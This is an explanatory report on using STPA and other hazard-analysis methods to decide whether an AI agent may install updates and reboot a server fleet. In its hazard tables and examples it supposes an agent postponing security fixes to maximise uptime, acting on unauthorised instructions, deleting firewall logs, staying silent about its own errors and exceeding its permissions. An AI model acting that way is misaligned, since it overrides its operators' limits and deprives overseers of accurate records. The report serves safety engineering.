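An agent can postpone updates by sending no command, but to disable them it must change a setting. The table covers postponement, so the company must separately check whether the agent's account can switch off the update service or edit the deadlines. Both of the Directorate's examples are illustrations, so they show what to look for but don't measure how often agents behave this way.

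### From causes to safety constraints

For each cause, the analysts write a safety constraint that someone can test. A tester can check "The update service must refuse a command that would leave fewer than 360 servers working" by sending such a command and seeing what happens, but has no way to test "The agent should take care with reboots." Each constraint also needs an owner, who checks that it still holds after the system changes.

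The wording of the rule needs several attempts. Suppose the update service counts the working servers when each command arrives. With 380 servers working, two commands arrive together for different groups of 20. Each check shows that 360 servers would remain, so both commands run and only 340 are left. This resembles the fault at AWS, where a check was out of date by the time the program acted on it. The company therefore changes the rule to count servers already due to reboot as out of use.

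The new rule can also block a needed fix. If a software flaw crashes 50 servers, leaving only 350 working, the update service will not install the fix even on the crashed servers. Updating them would not reduce service to customers, so the rule should apply only to working servers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends repeating the STPA process with the modified control structure, since every safeguard is a controller that can act wrongly.

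The finished entry can be traced from the loss to the person responsible:

- **Loss:** Customers cannot use the service for several hours.
- **Hazard:** Fewer than 360 servers can answer requests.
- **Unsafe control action:** The agent sends "install update and reboot" for a group of 20 when more than 20 other servers are out of use.
- **Cause:** The inventory is up to an hour old and does not show servers that the technician has just taken out.
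- **Safety constraint:** The update service must not take working servers out of use unless at least 360 will remain. It counts them when the command arrives and treats servers already due to reboot as out.
- **Test:** In a copy of the system, take 21 servers out without refreshing the inventory and send the command for a group. The update service must refuse. Then restore one server and send commands for two groups at the same moment. It must accept only one.
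- **Owner:** The engineer in charge of the update service.

The other three causes lead to these constraints:

| Cause | Safety constraint | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading success message | The update service must not start a group until every server in the previous group has answered a test request | Install a dummy update that reports success and then stops servers from starting; the run must end after 20 servers | Head of monitoring |
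| Instruction without authority | The agent must be able to install only updates that the operations team has approved, and must have no means of deleting logs | From an account outside the team, ask for an unapproved update and for the deletion of logs; neither may happen | Head of security |
| Goal that rewards the wrong thing | The monitoring system must alert the technician on day 12 to any server without a security fix, and every server must have the fix by day 14 | Tell a test agent to maximise uptime and move the clock to day 12; the alert must arrive, and the technician must be able to install the fix by day 14 | Operations manager |

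None of these constraints relies on the agent to report its own mistakes. The monitoring system sends the alert about missing fixes because an agent that has decided to postpone an update may see nothing to report.

### What an AI model changes in the method

In an ordinary program, an engineer can find in the code how the controller judges the state of the system. The handbook describes a brake controller that wrongly concludes an aircraft has stopped because the wheel speed briefly drops to zero, and an engineer can find and correct the rule behind that error. A language model has no line of code that stores the number of working servers. The company can read the text the model received, including the inventory and any notes in its memory, but cannot see how the model turned that text into a command. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that an agent can act differently on prompts that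 appear identical.

The analysts therefore cannot rule out by inspection that the agent will have correct information and still send the wrong command. Tests can only help them estimate how often this happens. If an agent makes no such error in 300 independent trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. At 1,000 server updates a month in groups of 20, the agent sends 50 commands, so a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean about one wrong command every two months, even if the trials resembled real work perfectly. This is why the limit of 360 servers belongs in the update service, where engineers can read the rule and test it directly.

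STPA already deals with controllers whose thinking nobody can inspect, since it treats people as part of the system. A technician's picture of the servers can be wrong, just as an agent's can. The company can put an agent through the same situation hundreds of times in a copy of the system, which it could not reasonably do with a technician. But it probably knows more about how its technicians react to strange situations, because it has worked with them for years.

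*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the analysis into the model itself. This version also looks for hazards in the model's training data and development process, and describes what the layers inside the model do. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency brake for vehicles. A company that buys its language model from a supplier usually has no access to the training data and little influence over the development, so it could apply only a small part of the method.

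The other main difference is that the set of possible actions is open. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 scenarios for their causes. That is a lot of work, but the list of commands is finite. An agent that can type anything into a command line has no finite list, and it can also combine harmless commands into a harmful sequence.

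The company can narrow the tool until its possible actions can be listed. If the command accepts only an approved update and the name of one group, the analysts can check every combination that matters. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., 2026) also adapts STPA to agents' tools. If the agent needs a command line, the analysts can group actions by their effect and ask which of them could take a server out of use, remove a copy of the data or alter a record. This is less thorough, but it follows the handbook's advice to begin with broad actions and add detail later. It also has them consider what the agent's account can do, which mattered more at PocketOS than the task the agent had been given.

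Language models can help draft the analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues use a model to draft unsafe control actions and their causes, and an engineer reviews the drafts and discards the wrong ones. They cite two earlier studies in which about half or fewer of such drafts were correct. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI analysis tool and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the results. The server company should therefore not let the update agent supply the only description of its own permissions.

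Teams may have time to do the work without such help. Thomas and colleagues report that Google engineers took 26 engineer-hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that was already approved and ready to ship. According to the USENIX article, each analysis takes engineer-weeks for some of Google's most complex systems. Both figures come from Google, whose engineers are experienced with the method, so a first attempt elsewhere would probably take longer.

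### The decision record

The analysis ends with the company's decision to grant the permission as requested, grant it with limits, or refuse it. Refusal is right if no constraint works against a serious hazard. If the update service could not count the working servers, for example, nothing reliable would stop the agent from taking down too many.

In the server example, the count of working servers and the check after each group pass their tests. The test for log deletion fails, because the account that installs software can also delete the firewall logs. The analysts have not yet found a constraint that protects the three groups holding customers' data. The company therefore grants the permission with limits:

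- The agent may install approved updates and reboot servers in 17 of the 20 groups, one group at a time.
- For the three groups with customers' data, it still proposes updates, and a technician confirms and installs them.
- The permission takes effect only after the firewall logs have moved to a machine that the agent's account cannot reach and the test has passed.

If the updates are spread evenly, the agent can install 850 of the 1,000 each month without waiting for a person. Excluding the three groups slows the company down somewhat, but an error there could destroy data that a reboot would not restore.

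The decision is still open to dispute because the Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, and gives system resets as an example. The company can answer that a failed reboot of one group stays within its margin of 40 servers. That answer holds only while the count and the checks after each group work, so the record should include the argument along with the test results.

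The record also lists the assumptions behind the decision, such as the model version, the commands its tools accept and the need for 360 servers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a related rule for advanced AI systems. If a model's abilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can cover, the organisation should strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover. For the server company, a new model version or growth in traffic is a reason to repeat the tests.

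## Which other methods are there, and do any of them prevent losses?

Engineers analysed hazards for decades before STPA, and they still use the older methods in factories, aircraft and chemical plants. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) help them find what could go wrong. They use fault trees and bow-tie diagrams to work out how an accident could happen, and layers of protection analysis to estimate how often it will. The server company could use any of these methods to examine the permission it wants to give its agent.

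### FMEA and its misleading scores

In FMEA, analysts list every part of a system, the ways it can fail and what would follow. On the 400 servers, a disk may fill up during an installation and make the server hang, the update service may crash halfway through a group, or the inventory may stop refreshing. FMEA is good at catching faults like these because analysts who work from a complete list of parts are unlikely to skip one.

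The method is weaker at catching the stale inventory, because no part has failed. The stale inventory can lead the agent to reboot a third group while the technician has two others out of use. An experienced analyst might still write down "inventory out of date", but the method would not prompt them to.

Many teams then rank the failures. They give each one a number from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for detection, where a high detection number means that staff will probably not notice the failure in time. They multiply the three numbers and deal with the highest products first. Suppose the server company has these two entries:

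| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last copy of some customers' data is destroyed | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| A reboot takes ten minutes longer than planned | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

By this ranking, the company would work on slow reboots before it protected the data.

The numbers only show order. Severity 10 is worse than severity 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no fixed meaning. Using real quantities can reverse the ranking. If the data loss would cost $5 million, its cause arises once in ten years, and staff fail to catch one case in ten, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. If a slow reboot costs $2,000, happens every month and escapes notice one time in five, the expected cost is $4,800 a year, about a tenth as much, even though the reboot has the higher score.

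A small disagreement between analysts can also reverse the order of the failures. If another analyst gives the data loss a detection rank of 4 instead of 3, its product rises from 60 to 80. A team can avoid the worst mistakes by first examining every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

### HAZOP guide words

In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, a team states the intention of each step, meaning what is supposed to happen, and then applies a list of guide words to think of departures from it. At a chemical plant, the team might apply "more" to the flow in a pipe and ask what happens if too much liquid arrives. For the server company, an intention might be "install version 8.2 on the 20 servers of group 7, then reboot them".

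| Guide word | Departure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent never sends the command | The security flaw stays open |
| More | The command covers three groups | Only 340 servers remain |
| Part of | The update installs but the servers do not reboot | The old version keeps running while the inventory lists the new one |
| As well as | The agent also deletes the firewall logs | Nobody can trace an intruder |
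| Other than | The command goes to a group that holds customers' data | One copy of the data is at risk |
| Late | The reboot starts just before the busiest hour | Little time remains to repair a failed update |

The "part of" row is useful. The company had noted in its STPA that the inventory might wrongly show the new version on a server, and the guide word leads to a way this could happen.

HAZOP can miss the stale inventory for a different reason than FMEA. It looks for departures from what the company intended, and rebooting group 7 is what the company intended, even if two other groups are already down. The team would notice the danger if it also applied the guide word "less" to the number of servers in use. A technician who has run short of servers before is more likely to suggest this than someone who has only read the design.

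### Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

A fault tree begins with one unwanted event and branches down to its causes. The server company might put "fewer than 360 servers can answer requests" at the top. An "or" gate below it joins events that could each cause this alone, such as a faulty update that stops servers from starting, or the agent taking out too many. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen to cause the event above. The agent can take out too many servers with a command for one group only if more than 20 others are already out of use and the update service accepts the command anyway, so preventing either condition would prevent this.

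Analysts can then look for the smallest combinations of events that would cause the top event. If a combination contains only one event, nothing else has to fail for the top event to happen. At PocketOS, a tree for "live data and our own backups both gone" would have had a single-event combination, because Railway stored both on the same volume.

A fault tree contains only the causes its analysts thought of. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) lists flawed requirements, software errors and bad interactions between components among the causes that fault tree analysis overlooks. The stale inventory is one such interaction. An analyst who already knows about it can add it as a branch, but the method gives little help in discovering it.

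In a bow-tie diagram, the unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts draw the safeguards on the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the event. On the left, the server company would put the count of working servers and the check after each group. On the right, it would put whatever limits the damage once fewer than 360 servers are working, and it might find that its only entry is "call the technician". A manager can see this gap more quickly in the diagram than in a long table.

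The diagram can also make protection look better than it is. If the monitoring system supplies the count on the left and raises the alarm on the right, it appears as two safeguards, but a single fault could disable both.

### Layers of protection and dependent safeguards

In layers of protection analysis, analysts consider one scenario at a time. They estimate how often the initiating event happens and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

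Suppose the server company kept a reviewer who approved every command. The agent sends 600 commands a year, and 12 of them would take too many servers out of use. The safeguards are the reviewer, the update service's count of working servers, and the monitoring system, which can cancel a command during a short delay before the reboot. Each misses one wrong command in ten. If they fail independently, the company can expect:

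12 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.012 losses a year

That is about one loss in 83 years. But the reviewer may see only the agent's own summary, which says that 400 servers are in use and group 7 is ready. If the agent has read an outdated inventory, the summary repeats the error and the reviewer has no reason to object. He then adds nothing, and the calculation becomes:

12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12 losses a year

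The company should now expect a loss about every eight years, although its procedure still lists three safeguards. If the update service also takes its count from the monitoring system, a wrong count there gets past both of them. In the worst case they always fail together, and the estimate rises to 1.2 losses a year, a hundred times the original.

Even a little dependence between safeguards can cause most of the losses. Suppose the three safeguards usually fail independently, but in one case in a hundred a shared fault, such as a broken network connection, disables all of them. The shared fault causes 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 losses a year, and independent failures add only about 0.012. A fourth safeguard that depends on the same connection would reduce the total from about 0.132 to 0.121. Removing the shared connection would prevent far more losses.

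For this reason, the method lets analysts count a safeguard only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards. A reviewer could count as a safeguard if he checked the number of working servers using a source that neither the agent nor the update service relies on.

Analysts also need evidence for the failure rates. If testers put 30 wrong commands in the reviewer's queue and he misses three, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. Layers of protection analysis also cannot replace STPA or HAZOP, because analysts must find the scenario by some other method before they can calculate anything.

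### Do the analyses find hazards that others miss?

The most direct comparison of STPA with older methods comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Experts from the agency, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' aviation organisation and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. More than 80 per cent of these experts had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety problems that were found when the systems were in use, which neither the experts nor the earlier teams had known about.

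The experts found real flaws in design, requirements, operations and the way people worked with the systems, which independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. The project hid the known problems from the experts, which was a strength because they could not work back from the answer. However, the choice of systems favoured STPA, because each system had passed the standard assessment and then shown a problem in service, so the standard methods had already failed on these problems. A fairer test would include problems that the standard methods had caught, to see whether STPA catches them as well. The project's key findings list what STPA added but do not list anything it missed.

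The study also compared STPA with a whole assessment process, which in aviation includes FMEA and fault trees, so it cannot show how STPA compares with FMEA alone. The participants judged the results themselves, in surveys and interviews. Most believed STPA would catch the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they gave that opinion years after the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

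Google's evidence is closer to the server company's case because it concerns computer operations. In 2021, Falzone and Thomas described a pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a Google service. They concluded that doing the analysis beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The project team made this judgement after the incidents had happened. To weigh it, a reader would also need to know how many major incidents the analysis would not have prevented, and how many of the defects it identified would never have caused trouble.

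Google has since used the method more widely. According to a USENIX article by its engineers, the company has found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to outages and dealt with them before they caused any, through quick fixes and planned redesign. The article gives no outage rates for services with and without an analysis. It reports that failures at Google have become rarer over 25 years, but STPA training began there only in 2021, when the company had already introduced many other safeguards, including gradual rollouts and isolation between systems.

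People often justify a method by counting the past incidents it would have prevented. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on reliability, questions this habit because reliability work improves the odds but cannot be relied on to remove a whole class of problem. Hindsight makes the count even less reliable. On another blog, Entropic Thoughts, a self-described "amateur outsider" applied STPA to the AWS system behind the October 2025 outage and concluded that the method would have uncovered the problems in advance. The exercise shows that someone with limited public information can reach the right part of the system, but the blogger already knew which part had failed.

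Much of this evidence comes from STPA's developers. One of them, John Thomas of MIT, co-wrote the method's handbook, the aviation report and the account of Google's pilot. Success reported by analysts with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

### Do they prevent losses?

It is easier to show that a method finds hazards than that it prevents losses. To show that it prevents losses, researchers would have to randomly choose which of a set of similar services receive an analysis, then compare outages between the two groups. Suppose a service normally has one serious outage every two years and the analysis halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 95 services in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable services, and those that do may not want to leave half of them without an analysis.

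Neither the aviation project nor Google's pilot was a study of this kind, and neither examined an AI agent that maintains computers. In a related case, the US Air Force spent about one to two weeks applying STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) presents this as a successful project. Even a safe test flight would be weak evidence that STPA prevents losses, because the flight might have been safe without the analysis.

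An industry's safety record is also not enough to show whether these methods prevent losses. Airlines have few accidents, and their suppliers use FMEA and fault trees, but airlines also train pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate every crash. The server company should therefore use a hazard analysis to find weaknesses that it can confirm by testing. If a tester takes 21 servers out of use and the update service still accepts a reboot command for a group, the test has confirmed a weakness, regardless of what studies later find about the method.

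### Language models as analysts

STPA produces long lists, which language models can draft in minutes. So far, researchers have mainly measured whether the drafts have all the required parts, are consistent, and seem plausible to an engineer.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a paper from July 2026, describes a tool that combines a language model with an ordinary program. For every command, the program creates one slot for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping any of the four but cannot ensure that it fills a slot with the right case. For "install update and reboot", a model could fill all four slots with sensible sentences and never mention that three groups hold customers' data.

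The researchers ran the tool with five models on an automatic car brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The longer lists may contain more real hazards or more repetition, and the counts don't show which. When eight replies from one model were cut off, the tool recorded those slots as not applicable and logged the fact. An engineer who read only the finished table could therefore mistake a technical fault for a considered judgement.

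The researchers also applied the tool to its own design and searched the output for words matching 29 principles of good analysis, 21 about the analysis itself and eight about the records and controls around it. Two strong models together matched 18 of the 21 and all eight, while two weaker models matched 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Matching words is a crude test. In one analysis of a car brake, "failures were reported" followed by "prior to release" counted as a match for a principle about blocking unchecked reports. The paper also reports that an earlier result, in which fuller instructions seemed to produce more complete coverage, disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

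Their most carefully controlled experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or excessive confidence. Adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of requests handled fully safely from 10 to 80 per cent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific instructions improve how a model writes an analysis, but it provides little evidence about whether the hazards in the analysis are real or which ones are missing.

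Earlier tools left the same gap. Raeisdanaei and colleagues set out to measure how many of a model's unsafe control actions and causes an engineer would accept as valid, and how accurately the model linked them to hazards and losses. They took their test case from the STPA handbook, which is public, so the model may have seen the worked answer during training. The acceptance rate also covers only the entries the model wrote. If an engineer accepts 45 of 50 entries, the tool looks 90 per cent accurate even if the stale inventory is missing from both the model's list and the engineer's.

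Omissions matter most when the analysing model resembles the agent's own model. Suppose both wrongly take "success" from the update service to mean that a server has restarted. The agent will move on to the next group too soon, and the analysing model will not list this as a hazard. As with the safeguards, the benefit of a second analysis depends on whether both miss the same hazards. If the model and a human analyst each overlook one hazard in ten, both will miss one in a hundred if their omissions are independent, but still one in ten if they overlook the same hazards.

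Using models from several suppliers may help, and the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* can compare their results. But models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. Agreement is also difficult to measure. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given different names to the same controllers. Its replacement, which compares words, still gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compares meanings.

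Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that a model can counter an engineer's tendency to look only for the problems he expects. To keep that benefit without missing the problems that the model misses, the server company could have its technicians write their own list before they see the model's draft. It could also hide a few known faults in the system description and count how many the model finds.

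### Cost, stopping, consistency and probabilities

The most common practical objection to STPA is its cost. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, claim in their *STPA Handbook* that it turned out to be much cheaper than traditional ones. Learning STPA takes considerable effort. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop turned up. Most workshop attendees enjoyed the workshops but did not go on to analyse their own systems.

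A limited analysis can be fairly cheap. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a conference presentation, describes one that two facilitators and a programme owner completed in about 50 hours over four months. They called it accurate but "not exhaustive", and it covered a programme of training materials on generative AI, which was less hazardous than a server fleet. At $100 an hour, 50 hours would cost the server company $5,000. If an outage costs $20,000 an hour, the analysis pays for itself by preventing 15 minutes of outage, although building the safeguards will cost more than the analysis.

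STPA also has no rule for when to stop. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts looked for the causes of only the 110 they considered most important, and still arrived at 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. They reduced the requirements to 124 high-priority ones, 56 of which exposed gaps in existing aviation rules, policies or procedures. Setting priorities made the work manageable, but it left the causes of 207 unsafe control actions unexamined, and the analysts had to judge each action's importance before knowing what might cause it.

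A company can estimate how many unsafe control actions it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 16, with eight on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's entries. If it has also found 40 per cent of all unsafe control actions, its 16 entries imply a total of 40. Together the teams have found 28, so about 12 remain. If both teams tend to miss the same actions, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The company can therefore use the estimate as a reason to continue the analysis, but not as proof that it is complete.

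Results also vary with the analysts. Thomas and Young audited a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project had not produced what its sponsors expected. Of the 70 items in the audit, two did not apply. The team had not addressed 57, had partly addressed ten, had mostly addressed one and had fully addressed none. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training in the method and no plan for reviewing the work.

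Thomas and Young recommend training, an experienced facilitator and SAE J3307, a standard that sets out what a complete STPA must contain. SAE, an engineering association, published it in March 2025, when the project was already under way, so the low scores partly reflect requirements that the team could not have known at the start. The standard makes it easier to tell whether a team has done the steps, which is useful to a company that hires outside analysts, but it cannot guarantee that two competent teams will find the same hazards. Blaming every disappointing result on poor execution would also mean that no result could count against the method.

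Finally, STPA gives no probabilities, so the server company cannot use it to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price. STPA's defenders can answer that a made-up probability is worse than none, and that nobody has reliable failure rates for an agent in situations it has never met. Google's engineers add in the USENIX article that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must never happen, so it would be wrong to aim for an acceptable rate. That aim is reasonable, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which safeguard to build first.

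The server company can combine the methods by using STPA to find the ways the agent might take too many servers out of service, and layers of protection analysis on those for which it has measurements. Its technicians already approve or reject each of the agent's proposals, so it can count from its own records how often the agent would have sent a wrong command. Before it multiplies that error rate by the failure rates of its safeguards, it needs to check where each safeguard gets its information.

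## How should faster work be weighed against a smaller margin for error?

An agent that installs updates without waiting for a person saves staff time and closes security flaws sooner. It also gives people less time to notice a mistake before it spreads. A company can calculate part of this trade-off, but the worst losses are hard to include in the calculation.

### Damage before anyone stops the work

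After a first mistake, work usually continues until somebody notices and stops it. The damage depends on the pace of the work and on how long stopping takes:

servers affected = servers updated per minute × minutes until the work stops

Suppose an update prevents servers from starting, and the company needs ten minutes to notice this and halt the work. A technician who updates one server every 15 minutes will have reached one. An agent that updates one a minute will have reached ten, and ten such agents will have reached a hundred. The company can also divide its margin of 40 spare servers by the update rate to find out how long the margin would last, which is 40 minutes with one agent and four minutes with ten.

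| Who installs the faulty update | Servers reached in ten minutes | Time until fewer than 360 work |
|---|---|---|
| A technician, one server every 15 minutes | 1 | 10 hours |
| An agent, one server a minute | 10 | 40 minutes |
| An agent, a group of 20 every 15 minutes | 20 | 30 minutes |
| Ten agents, one server a minute each | 100 | 4 minutes |

Working faster adds the most risk when a single cause, such as a faulty software version, makes every update fail. If failures have separate causes, such as full disks on individual machines, 1,000 updates produce about the same number of failures at any pace, and few would happen in the same ten minutes.

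The time it takes to stop faulty work includes the time the fault takes to appear, which the company often cannot shorten. If an update makes a server run out of memory after six hours, a technician will have updated 24 servers by then, and an agent working at one a minute will have updated 360. Stopping the agent as soon as the first server fails would be too late for those 360. When a fault appears at once, the company can make up for the agent's speed by detecting the fault faster. An agent that works twice as fast does no more damage if the company stops it in half the time.

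### Why margins shrink after the decision

A margin for error that is wide enough when the company grants a permission may shrink later. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

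People can approach that boundary without noticing, because when one safeguard in a well-protected system lapses, nothing happens as long as the others work. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made decisions about its loading, passenger numbers, timetable and docking. Each was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none of them could see the state of all the safeguards.

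The server company could drift in the same way. Its manager shortens the pause between groups from 15 minutes to five because no update has failed for months. Another team borrows 20 of the spare servers for a new product. Neither change has any visible effect, but a faulty update would now leave too few servers working after five minutes instead of 30.

Rasmussen also cites the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These examples are evidence that drift happens, but because he started from accidents, they cannot show how many organisations drifted without having one or restored their margins in time.

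Rasmussen expected people to use up any margin that designers added, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. If the server company bought 40 more spare servers, somebody would probably suggest updating two more groups at once. Safety campaigns counter this tendency, but only while they continue. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. The company could display the number of working servers next to the limit of 360, and record every change to the pause or the spare capacity in the same place.

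Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, describes the same pressure within a single task as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). People divide limited time between preparing an action and carrying it out, so they cannot maximise both. They save time with familiar shortcuts, such as assuming that something is normally fine or that someone else will check it.

Such shortcuts can make the work possible. In one of Hollnagel's examples, air traffic controllers at Frankfurt shorten a standard radio message from about 4.7 seconds to 3.0. At peak times they handle more than 50 arrivals an hour, with about 14 messages each. At the standard length, those 700 messages would take 55 minutes of every hour, not counting the pilots' readbacks, compared with 35 minutes for the shortened version.

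A shortcut that has always worked can still end in an accident. Hollnagel quotes a 1931 report about a saw operator who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He had done so more than 1,500 times without injury before he lost his thumb. A technician who has approved 1,500 good proposals from an agent has a similar reason to stop reading them closely. Hollnagel argues that trading thoroughness for efficiency is never wrong in itself, and that people are expected to have been thorough only when hindsight shows that efficiency was a mistake. Since the company cannot expect staff to do every check in full, it needs to decide in advance which checks nobody may shorten.

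New technology adds to the pressure. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, states the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". He quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that designers meant much of the new equipment to reduce the burden on its operators, but leaders used it to demand more of them. Woods also warns against assuming that a machine can take over a person's job while everything around it stays the same.

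The server company expects to save $20 of staff time on each update. At $100 an hour, that is 12 minutes per update, or 200 hours a month. It may plan to spend some of those hours on better checks. If it cuts the night shift instead, the time to stop grows. If it raises the number of updates to 3,000 a month, the number of chances to fail triples. In either case, its original analysis no longer applies. Woods bases his law on observations of many workplaces, and he does not measure how much of an improvement organisations typically use up. The law is a reason for the company to record what the saved hours are for and check a year later whether it uses them that way.

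### Error budgets

Teams that run computer services often manage the conflict between speed and reliability with an error budget. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (site reliability engineering) defines the budget as one minus the availability target. A service with a target of 99.99 per cent can be unavailable 0.01 per cent of the time, and the team may use that allowance however it likes. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service with the same target receives 2.5 million requests a day, of which 250 may fail.

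Developers want to release changes quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes. The error budget gives both groups a number they can accept. Releases continue while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, teams usually hold back risky changes until the service has recovered.

Google treats a service's availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth $900, so an improvement that costs more than that does not pay for itself.

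Error budgets work well for frequent, small failures. If the server company allows ten failed updates in 1,000 and has counted nine by the middle of the month, it can slow the agent down before much harm is done. Counting failures gives far less warning of rare, large ones, because the company exceeds the budget only after it has suffered the loss. Suppose the company would tolerate an outage of the whole fleet once in 20 years. At that rate, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. If the agent has raised the true rate to once in two years, that chance is still 61 per cent.

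An error budget also treats all errors as equal unless someone weights them differently. Google compares two faults in a contacts application, one that stops profile pictures from loading and one that shows a user someone else's private contacts. Google considers it right to shut the whole service down while the second fault is repaired. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, the USENIX article on Google's use of STPA, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for web services that were largely stateless, meaning that they stored little data themselves. For losses such as leaked or destroyed data, they refer to "error budgets of zero".

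A budget of zero does not help a team detect a hazard early. Before Google's quota outage in 2021, the incorrect quota reduction had been pending for weeks, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the system as in a hazard state all that time. No request had failed because of it yet, so an error budget would have shown no problem. The server company therefore also needs to count how often it comes close to having fewer than 360 working servers.

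Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose an error budget for the quality of an agent's decisions. The agent would have more autonomy while plenty of the budget remained and less as it ran out. At the server company, the agent might go back to proposing updates after five wrong decisions in 1,000. This is sensible for mistakes that someone can recognise and count within days, but like any error budget, it is weak when the loss is rare. The paper's evidence comes from reported failures, available tools and public deployments, and does not show whether adjusting autonomy this way reduces losses.

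### The break-even point

For losses that the company can express in money, it can calculate how much extra risk the saved time is worth. The permission pays as long as

extra chance of failure × cost of a failure < saving per update

With a saving of $20 per update, the answer depends almost entirely on how far a failure spreads.

| | Failure stays within one group | Failure takes down the fleet |
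|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Highest extra chance per update | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| Extra failures at 1,000 updates a month | 4 a month | 1 in about 8 years |

The company also needs to know how often its technicians cause failures, because the calculation uses only the extra risk from the agent. If technicians cause a failure in 0.2 per cent of updates and the agent does so in 0.5 per cent, the extra risk is 0.3 percentage points. At $5,000 per failure, that costs an average of $15 per update, which leaves a gain of $5.

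In practice most failures stay within one group, but a few spread to the whole fleet. The $20 saving covers an extra failure rate of 0.3 per cent only if the average failure costs less than $6,667. A contained failure already costs $5,000, so at most about one failure in 1,200 can spread to the whole fleet. The agent adds three failures a month, so this allows one fleet-wide failure in roughly 33 years. If containment failed more often than that, the company would gain little by making the agent slightly more accurate.

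Containment also changes what the company can realistically prove. About 750 updates without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.4 per cent, but supporting a rate below 0.001 per cent would take about 300,000 updates without a failure, or 25 years of work.

The company can use the same method to judge whether a restriction is worth its cost. When it decided to leave the three groups with customers' data to a technician, it gave up the saving on 150 updates, or $3,000 a month. If losing that data would cost $5 million, the restriction is worth $3,000 a month unless the agent would add less than a 0.06 per cent chance of loss each month, or about one loss in 140 years. The company has no evidence that the added risk is that low, so the restriction looks worth its cost.

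### What the average leaves out

Comparing average savings with average losses can mislead if a single loss could bankrupt the company, because it would not be there to collect the later savings. Suppose the agent saves $20,000 a month with a new permission but adds a 0.5 per cent chance each month of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a month, so the company seems to gain $10,000 a month by granting the permission. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one such loss is 45 per cent, and a company that could not survive the loss would be accepting that chance of bankruptcy.

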